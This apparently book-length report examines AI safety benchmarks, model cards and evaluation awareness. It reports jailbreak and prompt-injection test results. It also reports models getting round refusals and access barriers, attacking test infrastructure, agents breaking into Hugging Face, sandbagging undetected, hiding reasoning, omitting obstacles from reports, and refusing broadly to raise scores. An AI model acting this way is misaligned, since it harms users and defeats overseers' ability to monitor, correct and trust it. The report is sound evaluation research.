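In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five benchmarks that all take their hazard categories from AI companies' usage policies. They collected answers from 13 open models to each benchmark's prompts, then had every benchmark's evaluator judge all the answers. The ForbiddenQuestions evaluator marked 97% of the answers to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe. StrongREJECT's evaluator marked about 45% of the same answers as unsafe, and JailbreakBench's about 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions evaluator flagged almost anything that resembled an answer, while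 JailbreakBench's required specific harmful details. A violation rate published without the grading rules is therefore very hard to interpret.

Agreement also varied by hazard. On fraud, the benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). On privacy, the correlation was only 0.29. Within a single benchmark, the privacy ranking had a much higher correlation, 0.69, with the rankings for other hazards, so a model's place in a privacy ranking depended more on the choice of benchmark than on anything the privacy tests had in common. Khan and Hadfield-Menell regard this analysis as exploratory because they matched the hazards by name, and two benchmarks may use the same label for different things. For instance, only one of Larch and AILuminate would count the answer to prompt 417 as a privacy violation.

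In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Agreement between two benchmarks was better predicted by whether both used an evaluator model than by whether both were meant to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove bad design, because a concept such as bias may have several distinct parts.

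Other benchmarks agree because they reward cautious models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), an analysis of eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, found that three underlying abilities, including strictness in refusing, accounted for most of the differences in scores. Models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on a third, which checks whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. A model may therefore score higher on safety because it refuses more requests of every kind.

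### Safety scores that track capability

A safety suite may also turn out to measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score and calculated how closely safety scores correlated with it. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was lower, at about 0.68. A company could therefore train a larger model and present the better scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

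Safety scores on a test of sycophancy had a correlation of −0.67 with capability, so more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The three main bias tests had low correlations with capability.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but later studies have found the same problem in some tests. Desai and colleagues report that accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, correlates more closely with reasoning ability than with other bias tests. In one BBQ-style question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

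Tests of AI agents give mixed results on whether more capable models are safer. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which covers agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, more capable models generally behaved more safely, although some still acted on unchecked assumptions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between capability and safety can depend on how a benchmark calculates its score. R-Judge asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Models with more general knowledge were better at the task overall (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly better at recognising the safe records (0.16). Worse, a program that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

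A good result can be true even if scores on the test correlate with capability. If Larch-3 repeats fewer misconceptions because it knows more, its users read fewer falsehoods. But the improvement is weak evidence that Larch took precautions, since the score might have risen without any safety work.

### What a weak test can still show

Kaur rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. If the prompts are independent, a run of 520 prompts with no violations multiplies the odds that the violation rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by almost 14. A reproducible harmful answer also proves that the model can produce it, even if the prompt is unrepresentative.

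Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results support a modest version of this defence. Across the combinations of prompts and evaluators they compared, Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models. Two models whose modifiers had removed their refusals always ranked among the four least safe. The rankings in the middle were much less stable, and one finance model moved nine places. A flawed suite can thus show that a model has lost its refusals, but it may not show which of two ordinary competitors is safer.

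Comparisons between versions of one model are often more reliable because testers can keep the prompts, settings and evaluator the same, which cancels some of the errors. Large changes are easy to see, as when SecureBio retested the repaired GPT-6.2 Astra, but small ones take many prompts to detect. Kaur estimates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, recommends statistical models that estimate how difficult each prompt is and separate the sources of variation in the scores.

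Even a precise comparison can get the direction of a change wrong if the suite's mix of uses doesn't match actual use. Suppose an update halves Larch-3's violation rate on single questions, from 0.1% to 0.05%, but raises the rate in long conversations from 5% to 6%. On a suite made up almost entirely of single questions, the overall rate falls from 0.149% to 0.11%, but among users who spend 40% of their time in long conversations, it rises from 2.06% to 2.43%.

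## What published model cards report and leave out

Model cards began as documents of one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed a standard format for comparing models on fairness and ethics as well as accuracy. The paper was presented at a conference in January 2019, the date most later papers give.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a format with nine headings. Under "model details", the developer gives the version, release date, licence and a contact, and under "intended use" it explains what the model is for. "Factors" are the groups of people and the conditions that might affect the model's performance. Three more headings cover the metrics, the evaluation data and the training data, and "quantitative analyses" holds the results for each factor. The last two headings are "ethical considerations", which includes foreseen risks and what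 the developer did about them, and "caveats and recommendations".

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. They wanted developers to report results for separate groups because an average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. Larch's "safe responses: 98%" similarly hides an 8% violation rate on privacy. The format's main weakness is that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, which Mitchell and colleagues accepted, as *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes.

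The nine headings suit a model built for one task. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) adapted them to European regulation and moved the data sections to a separate card. AI companies have changed the format much more. A system card for a general-purpose model is mostly about risks and safeguards, which the original format covers in part of one heading. It also gives the reasons for releasing the model, which have no heading in the original.

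### Training data and content rules

OpenAI published its model card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. (GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.) The card opens with seven main findings, six of which are favourable or describe precautions. The other is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product, so readers can rely on that finding more than on the favourable ones.

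OpenAI describes the contents of the training data in one sentence, stating that the datasets were diverse and that it filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, but outsiders cannot check any of these claims.

The content tests get far more space. They measure how often the model's answers and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. The main set consists of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. Other sets cover images, agents that can take actions, users under 18, and conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, so a model can't get good results overall by refusing everything.

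When a model card gives scores for each category, readers can check the developer's summary against the figures. OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, for example, gives scores in 11 categories for a fast "instant" version and a slower "thinking" version. The thinking version matched or beat its predecessor in every category. The instant version did much better than its predecessor on mental health (0.995, up from 0.883) but worse in five categories, including hate (0.802, down from 0.897) and harassment (0.770, down from 0.836), which matter to anyone choosing a model for a public forum.

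The reader still has to trust OpenAI's choice of conversations and its grading of the answers. OpenAI built the main set around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 1% of requests, but mostly on different ones. A test of only the older model's failures would score the older model at 0% and the newer one at about 99%. OpenAI's set is unlikely to be that extreme, and Astra may well be safer than Sol, but the selection makes the size of any improvement hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use and that readers should not compare the scores with those in earlier cards. The figures for older models may also differ from those published at launch, because OpenAI may have retested later versions.

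Settings also differ between parts of a card. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it runs content tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most users get, and capability tests at the highest, to find the limit of what the model can do. Both choices are sensible, but a buyer who plans to run the model at its highest setting has content scores from the lowest.

A card may also cover only some of the versions on sale. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for instance, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

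### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect the product. For the simpler test, attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports the share of attacks that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. It acknowledges that the older models were bound to do worse because the attackers had targeted them. OpenAI also says that half the prompts came from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. Only OpenAI can verify this, but if it is true, Astra's good results on that half can't be due to familiarity with the attacker.

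In a harder test that is closer to a real attack, the attacker reads each answer and changes its approach over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, and reports how the success rate changes as n grows.

Prompt injection is a related attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. The security firm Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from a public contest and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol.

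The two results for Astra differ greatly, partly because they count different things. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would grow to about 3% over 15 independent attempts. The attacks also differed, and Gray Swan's figure is for a version with safeguards on. Both tests show a large improvement over Sol, and here the reader can compare the developer's result with an outside one. A reader who saw only "99.79%" would probably underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

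### Health advice and factual errors

The health results are the easiest part of the card to check. HealthBench is a public test of health advice, so anyone with access to Astra can run it. OpenAI also publishes its formula for adjusting the scores, which it uses because longer answers tend to earn more points. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, an answer of 2,000 characters needs no adjustment, and every further 500 characters cost 1.47 points. Astra's unadjusted score was 68.2 and its average answer had 3,185 characters. The penalty is therefore

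(3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 × 1.47 ≈ 3.5

which gives 64.7, the adjusted score in the card. The same calculation for Sol gives 60.5, which also matches.

A table can look in order and have correct arithmetic but still contain wrong numbers. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, OpenAI replaced Astra's HealthBench figures because it had configured the test wrongly. It deserves credit for recording the correction in a public change log.

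OpenAI tests mental health separately, with simulated users who hold long and deliberately difficult conversations with the model. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, which can make a serious failure look small. A 20-message conversation in which one message encouraged self-harm could still score 95%. A parent or a court would probably care more about the share of conversations that contained any such message.

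OpenAI tests for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, using real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported an error. It measures whether the new model makes any mistake and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the results do not show how often Astra is wrong in everyday use. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because it relies on users' private conversations.

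### Alignment

The alignment tests check whether the model stays within the limits its developer and users have set. The table gives some of the results. OpenAI ran the first three tests at the highest reasoning setting.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Trying to get round a second model's refusal to allow an action | 5% | 0% |
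| Warnings at work | Looking for a way past an "access denied" message or similar barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Planted shortcut | Attacking the test's own infrastructure when the assigned task is too hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions left by other agents | 52% | 0% |
| Office tasks | Causing harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office tasks, with rules on when to ask the user first | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |

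This is unusually informative. OpenAI describes each scenario, names the comparison model and reports failures as well as successes. It built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have been trained on them. It also gives separate rates for each kind of harm in the office results, which let a reader find exceptions. For example, the rules on when to ask the user before acting cut Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but did not reduce its rate of data leaks, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%.

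Results of zero need the most careful interpretation, because how much each one rules out depends on the number of independent runs. The planted-shortcut test involved only two pieces of infrastructure, and OpenAI describes the result as limited evidence about other tasks. OpenAI developed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It states in the card that it did not build training exercises to target the test, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

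OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave if the company's own staff used it for programming. Across more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This test has the most realistic material, since it replays real work. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from better concealment. Concealment is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the card's other tests count actions, which are harder to hide, and they also favour Astra. But readers can't work out how much it explains from the published figures.

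The alignment part of the card changed twice in the month after release. On 9 September, OpenAI added explanations and limitations, rewrote the part on how Astra reasons about being graded or monitored, and removed a chart comparing models on that measure. On 22 September, it reported updating some of the alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone who relies on a card as evidence should keep a dated copy.

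### Dangerous capabilities and safeguards

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause serious harm. Under its safety framework, OpenAI uses the results to assign the model a level such as "High" or "Critical". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

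Mowshowitz quotes the ratings in the November card for GPT-6.2 Astra: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and High for AI self-improvement, the first time OpenAI has released a model at that level. In the card, OpenAI separates the tests it used to set each rating from "additional informational assessments".

A high rating is fairly credible, because it commits the company to expensive safeguards and invites criticism. A low rating requires more trust, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when instructed to evade them. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz worried that sandbagging might be part of the reason. He doubted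 that the model deserved a Critical rating for biology, but he was not confident about this.

The safeguards are even harder for outsiders to check. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists encrypted copies of the model, tighter access controls, monitoring that can alert staff to stop a task, and alignment tests that the model had to pass before wider internal use. It paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. Customers can probe the filters on the public product, but they can't see whether OpenAI encrypted a file or how quickly anyone responds to an alert. A description of these measures is evidence that the company has a plan, but evidence that the plan works would include the number of alerts, the share that were real and how long staff took to respond.

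### Outside tests and the decision to release

An outside tester's result is most useful when the tester publishes it independently, because readers can then compare two accounts of the same model. SecureBio independently published its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. The report also compares SecureBio's work with AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments.

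A reader could also easily misread a single row of SecureBio's results. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology filters off scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions, so the score is the model's accuracy on the questions it answered. It does not show how much help a member of the public could get from the product with its filters on.

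Other outside involvement is difficult to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 partners who had early access to the model. The number alone does not show whether any of them were looking for hazards.

Finally, a system card explains why the company thought it could release the model. The GPT-6.2 card bases this argument on the model's capability ratings and the safeguards OpenAI applied in response, which OpenAI describes as its strongest yet. A reader can compare the ratings with the company's published framework and check that the card describes each safeguard the framework requires. But the company itself judges whether those safeguards are sufficient, and it profits from the release.

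Mowshowitz accepts many of the facts in the GPT-6.2 card but disputes the conclusion. He praises OpenAI for reporting the self-improvement rating and a decline in jailbreak resistance, which the company partly fixed. But he does not expect the extra monitoring to be enough "if it mattered most". OpenAI found that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz regards even similar scores as a bad sign, because he expects test results to become more misleading as models get better at recognising tests. His criticism draws on information in the card, which is a good argument for publishing long cards even when readers have to take much of their content on trust.

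### Surveys of published cards

Few models have a card as detailed as Astra's. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared public documentation with the original proposal and found a wide gap between them. The largest survey, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. Card authors filled in the training section most consistently. They most often neglected environmental impact and the two sections most relevant to safety, evaluation and limitations.

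The researchers also experimented with adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. They found a moderate effect on downloads, which gives developers a modest commercial reason to write a card. They list ChatGPT among the aids for card writers, as a way to brainstorm a model's limitations. A survey would count a limitations section written that way as complete, even if nobody had tested the model.

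Those cards are mostly from small developers and are now several years old. *AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation for five leading models: GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4. It found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. Layouts still vary. OpenAI's September card puts alignment results before dangerous capabilities, while its November card reverses the order. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) works through Anthropic's latest card in order. That card starts with the tests that the company's safety framework calls for and leaves harmful requests until its fourth part.

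*Atlas* then built an automated system in which language models scored the documentation of 50 models for completeness. Safety testing and critical risks together made up 45% of the score. Leading companies such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The documentation lost the most points for missing information about deceptive behaviour, hallucination and child safety.

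The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a project led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how companies make and sell a model, including its training data, computing power and effects on society. The average score was 40 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers also introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

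xAI was therefore near the top of one ranking and at the bottom of another at about the same time. The *Atlas* gives most weight to safety and risk in the documentation of particular models, whereas the Index also covers matters such as data and use after release. "Transparent" can mean either, so a company that cites a transparency score in its defence should state what the score covers.

Published safety results are especially rare in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in October 2026 that it found them for only 31 of 857 Chinese model releases, or 3.6%. Developers had published nine of the 31 by the launch date, and the other 22 came too late to help anyone decide whether to adopt the model at launch. Late publication matters most for models with open weights, because a developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

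### What the counts leave open

Suppose Larch has a competitor, Alder, which tests its model on 50,000 prompts, repairs the faults it finds and publishes nothing. Larch tests on 1,000 prompts, ignores its privacy problem and publishes its row. A survey of published results would count only Larch as a developer that discloses its safety tests, even though Alder took more care.

SemiAnalysis's figures have the same limitation. They show that the public could see safety results for very few Chinese models, but developers may have tested the other 826 privately or sent the results only to a regulator. A developer that published results a month after launch may also have had them before launch, which would matter more in a negligence case than when it published them.

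The percentage can also depend on how researchers count releases. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a report only on the largest, researchers could count one documented release out of eight or treat the whole family as documented. Small variants need some testing of their own, since a compressed or retrained model can behave differently from the original. But a low percentage would be less alarming in a list full of minor variants than in a list of major models.

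The surveys also don't judge whether the disclosed tests were any good. Developers get credit on a checklist for reporting a bias test, even if the test mostly measures reasoning ability, as BBQ appears to. Larch would also get credit for its 98%. Automated scoring is another source of error, because a language model may count a confident paragraph as evidence that a test took place.

The surveys are much better at showing what is missing. If a card has no results for child safety, a school considering the model has no published evidence about it, even if the developer ran tests in private. The school can ask for the results, and it would learn something from a refusal that it could not learn from the card. Surveys also show how far disclosure is customary in the industry. If leading companies routinely publish jailbreak results, a competitor that publishes none may have to explain why. An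 industry-wide disclosure rate of 3.6% would make it harder to argue that the competitor had departed from custom.

### Standards for reporting test results

Several groups have proposed standards to make published results easier to judge. One of these, STREAM (2025), covers the reporting of tests for dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. Its developers consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. A report that follows STREAM explains what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results affected the company's decisions. The developers also supply a three-page template and examples of good reporting.

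*EvalCards* (2025) proposes a short, standard disclosure for evaluations of language models in general, intended to make results easier to reproduce and understand, and more useful to those who have to apply AI rules. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also proposes a consistent format for documenting test results.

A good standard would require Larch's card to report more than "safe responses: 98%". Larch would also have to give the version of the suite, the system prompt, whether the filters were on, and the number of answers it sampled per prompt, which was three. It would have to disclose that its staff's ratings matched the evaluator model's on 94 of 100 answers. It would also have to list the violation rate for each category, including the 8% for privacy, and explain what it did about that result before release. A customer could then see the privacy problem, and another laboratory could try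 to repeat the test.

Larch would still supply the information, and readers of a completed template could not tell whether its engineers had reported only their best run without inspecting the logs. The standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and companies with the most embarrassing results have the least reason to adopt them.

Reporting standards also don't set the level of safety a model must reach. *Evaluation Cards* offers no guidance on whether a score is good enough for a given use, and a reader of Larch's improved card would have the same problem. An 8% violation rate on privacy might be tolerable in a model that a few researchers use under supervision, but reckless in an app for people leaving abusive partners. Whether a rate is acceptable depends on who will use the model, how bad each failure would be and how difficult or expensive it would be to prevent.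 Safety frameworks do set thresholds for some dangerous capabilities, but each company writes its own framework.

Full disclosure also has risks. Developers may train later models on published prompts, and detailed descriptions of biology tests could help someone who wants to build a weapon. A developer can reduce both risks by publishing the method, the number of prompts and the results, and showing the prompts only to authorised reviewers, as MLCommons does with its 2026 jailbreak suite. The public must then rely on the reviewers' competence and independence as well as the developer's honesty.

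## Experiments on whether test behaviour carries over to use

Even a complete and honest model card describes a model only under the test conditions its developer chose. Researchers can measure how much a score depends on those conditions by changing one and rerunning the test. They have done this with attacks, repeated and reworded questions, questions that may have been in the model's training data, and clues that the model is being tested.

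### The same requests under attack

For AILuminate's first jailbreak test, in October 2025, Goel and colleagues gave 39 open-weight models 1,200 practice prompts, first as written and then rewritten with each of a set of widely known attack methods. The share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. According to MLCommons, 35 of the 39 models got a lower grade under attack (29 by one grade, six by two), and none got a better score. The share of safe answers fell in every hazard category, least for sexual content (6 points, from only 59%) and most for hate (26 points).

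The average depends heavily on which attacks the testers included. Two methods made the models much less safe and one had almost no effect, but the average weights them all equally, so adding more weak methods would make every model look more resistant. A real attacker would use whatever worked best. Almost every method cut the share of safe answers by more than 30 points on at least one model, and almost every method also made at least one other model safer, perhaps by confusing it.

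The evaluator model may account for part of the drop. Goel and colleagues used the same one for both rounds so that the scores would be comparable, but an evaluator can make more mistakes on one kind of answer than on another. The 29.7% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier comes from a labelled sample of attack prompts. The rate must have been lower on the ordinary prompts, where the evaluator flagged only 20.1% of all answers. If the error rates from the sample held throughout the attack round, the true violation rate under attack would have been

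(39.9 − 29.7) ÷ (82.9 − 29.7) ≈ 19%

where 39.9% is the share of answers it flagged under attack and 82.9% is the share of real violations it caught. That is no worse than the rate measured without attacks. This is an extreme case, and false alarms alone can hardly explain drops of more than 30 points. But the overall figure of 20 points is only a rough estimate of the damage.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used a more accurate evaluator. Goel and colleagues tested five models that accept images as well as text. The share of safe answers fell from 83.3% to 58.0% under attack, although one model did better. The evaluator had missed 5.5% of violations and wrongly flagged 9.0% of acceptable answers, but these error rates were measured on ordinary prompts, not on attacks.

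The jailbreak findings in Stanford HAI's AI Index come from the same MLCommons results, so the two count as one experiment. The AI Index also gives a reason to run jailbreak tests. Most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, an older set of safety benchmarks, and those scores are too close together to tell the models apart.

Attacks reveal much clearer differences between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers tried, and the testers put the cost of breaking either model at $14,000 or more. Less than $300 was enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. A dollar figure is easier than a percentage to compare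 with a likely attacker's resources, but it depends on the testers' skill and could fall sharply once somebody publishes a working method.

The success of an attack can also depend on the length of the conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and again in longer conversations that adapted to the model's replies. Success rates ranged across the models from 2% to 65% for single messages and from 8% to 88% for conversations. The rate was more than 54 percentage points higher in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast without its reasoning mode, but lower for all three of Amazon's Nova models. With Grok's reasoning mode on, the success rate in conversations was 45 points lower than with it off, so a customer could lose most of a model's resistance by changing one setting.

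The gap between a model's ordinary safety score and its score under attack varies so much between models that no standard adjustment can convert the first into the second. A developer that wants to claim that its model resists jailbreaks has to test it against them in the configuration it sells.

### Repeated and reworded questions

A model can also fail without any attack, just because someone repeats a question or rewords it slightly. The most careful recent measurement of this concerns ability, not safety. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four simple questions, an original and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

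The usual score is the share of single answers that are correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that k answers to the same question would all be correct. If a model got c of its n answers right, that chance is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. A model that gets a question right five times out of six scores 83% on the usual measure. The chance that four of its answers are all correct is C(5, 4) ÷ C(6, 4) = 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

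The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers, but 29 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

Errors tended to recur on the same questions, so they affected fewer families. GPT-6.2 Astra got 16 answers in a row right in 92.4% of families, compared with the roughly 70% expected if each answer had had an independent 97.8% chance of being right.

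Rewording the questions exposed failures that repeating them would have missed. Among the 12 best models, most of the question families with any failure had only one version that the model ever got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version. So a correct answer to one version of a question is weaker evidence than one might expect that a model will answer similar versions correctly.

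Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on a random set of easy questions. They also counted a refusal as a failure, whereas a safety suite usually counts it as a success. Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its strict score by 4.4 points. The ranking is therefore not a ranking of safety, but the same formula would work for safe answers, which matter to a parent who cares whether the chatbot their child uses every day responds safely every time.

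The earlier experiment on Llama 3.1 8B repeated the same safety prompts, and about one answer in 13 differed from the model's usual verdict on a prompt. The nearest equivalent for rewording safety prompts is *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). It tested 35 open models on harmful requests in their original form and in four other framings, which changed the stated context but not the request. Calling the situation hypothetical raised the average compliance rate only from 18.0% to 18.1%, but that average concealed a 30-point rise in one mid-sized model.

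Nayan and colleagues ran identical harmless prompts under the different labels to check for random noise, and the results differed by only 0.14 points on average. The choice of evaluator mattered far more. When an AI model judged the answers, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing differed significantly from the original. When a program searched the same answers for keywords, only one combination did. A developer that relied on the keyword search would have wrongly concluded that framing did not affect its model's answers.

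### Questions a model may have seen before

AILuminate's practice and official sets let testers check for prior exposure by comparing scores on familiar and new prompts. Researchers can also change a crucial detail in a famous question. A model that has only memorised the original answer will still give it. In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. The 8% is approximate because an AI model assigned the causes after reading one failed answer per question, and a second AI model agreed with it 84% of the time. The figure also does not measure how much memorised questions raise scores, since it counts only cases where familiarity led to a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private to prevent future models from learning the answers.

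The same thing could happen with safety prompts. A model might have learned to refuse the published requests in a suite and still answer a new request for the same information. Training on published prompts could also distort the comparison between ordinary prompts and attacks. Goel and colleagues took their prompts from AILuminate's practice set, which developers can obtain. If a developer had trained on those prompts, its model's score on ordinary prompts would be too high, and some of the drop in score under attack would come from the unfamiliar wording rather than the attack itself.

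A model may also have learned about tests in general from its training data, which can include papers about AI evaluations, descriptions of particular benchmarks and news reports of famous failures. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues that suggests such knowledge may make a model behave more safely, even when it never mentions that it might be in a test.

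Keeping test prompts private doesn't solve this problem, because a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of tests, and did as well on OpenAI's private tests as on public ones.

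### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with the UK AI Security Institute, tested 12 models this way on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It reported the results as AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

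Li and colleagues also found two faults in earlier measurements. Models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so the mix of real transcripts could change which model appeared most aware. Questions that worked well on one model also sometimes worked badly on another, so a low score may mean only that the researchers used a question that didn't suit that model.

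This method measures only whether a model can tell that it is being tested. To find out whether the model was thinking about this during a test, researchers search its chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues recount that Anthropic found such remarks rose from 20% to 80% as it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its later card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more of them than in prior models. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing firm Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's November card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs.

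These percentages come from different tests and can't be compared directly. They are also minimums, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Researchers therefore also look for awareness in a model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether the prompt came from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could make this distinction in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

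Williams and colleagues applied three measures to the same model, GPT-5.2, and compared tests with real ChatGPT conversations.

| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
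| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row has the sharpest contrast, but the explanation is fairly ordinary. The model mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

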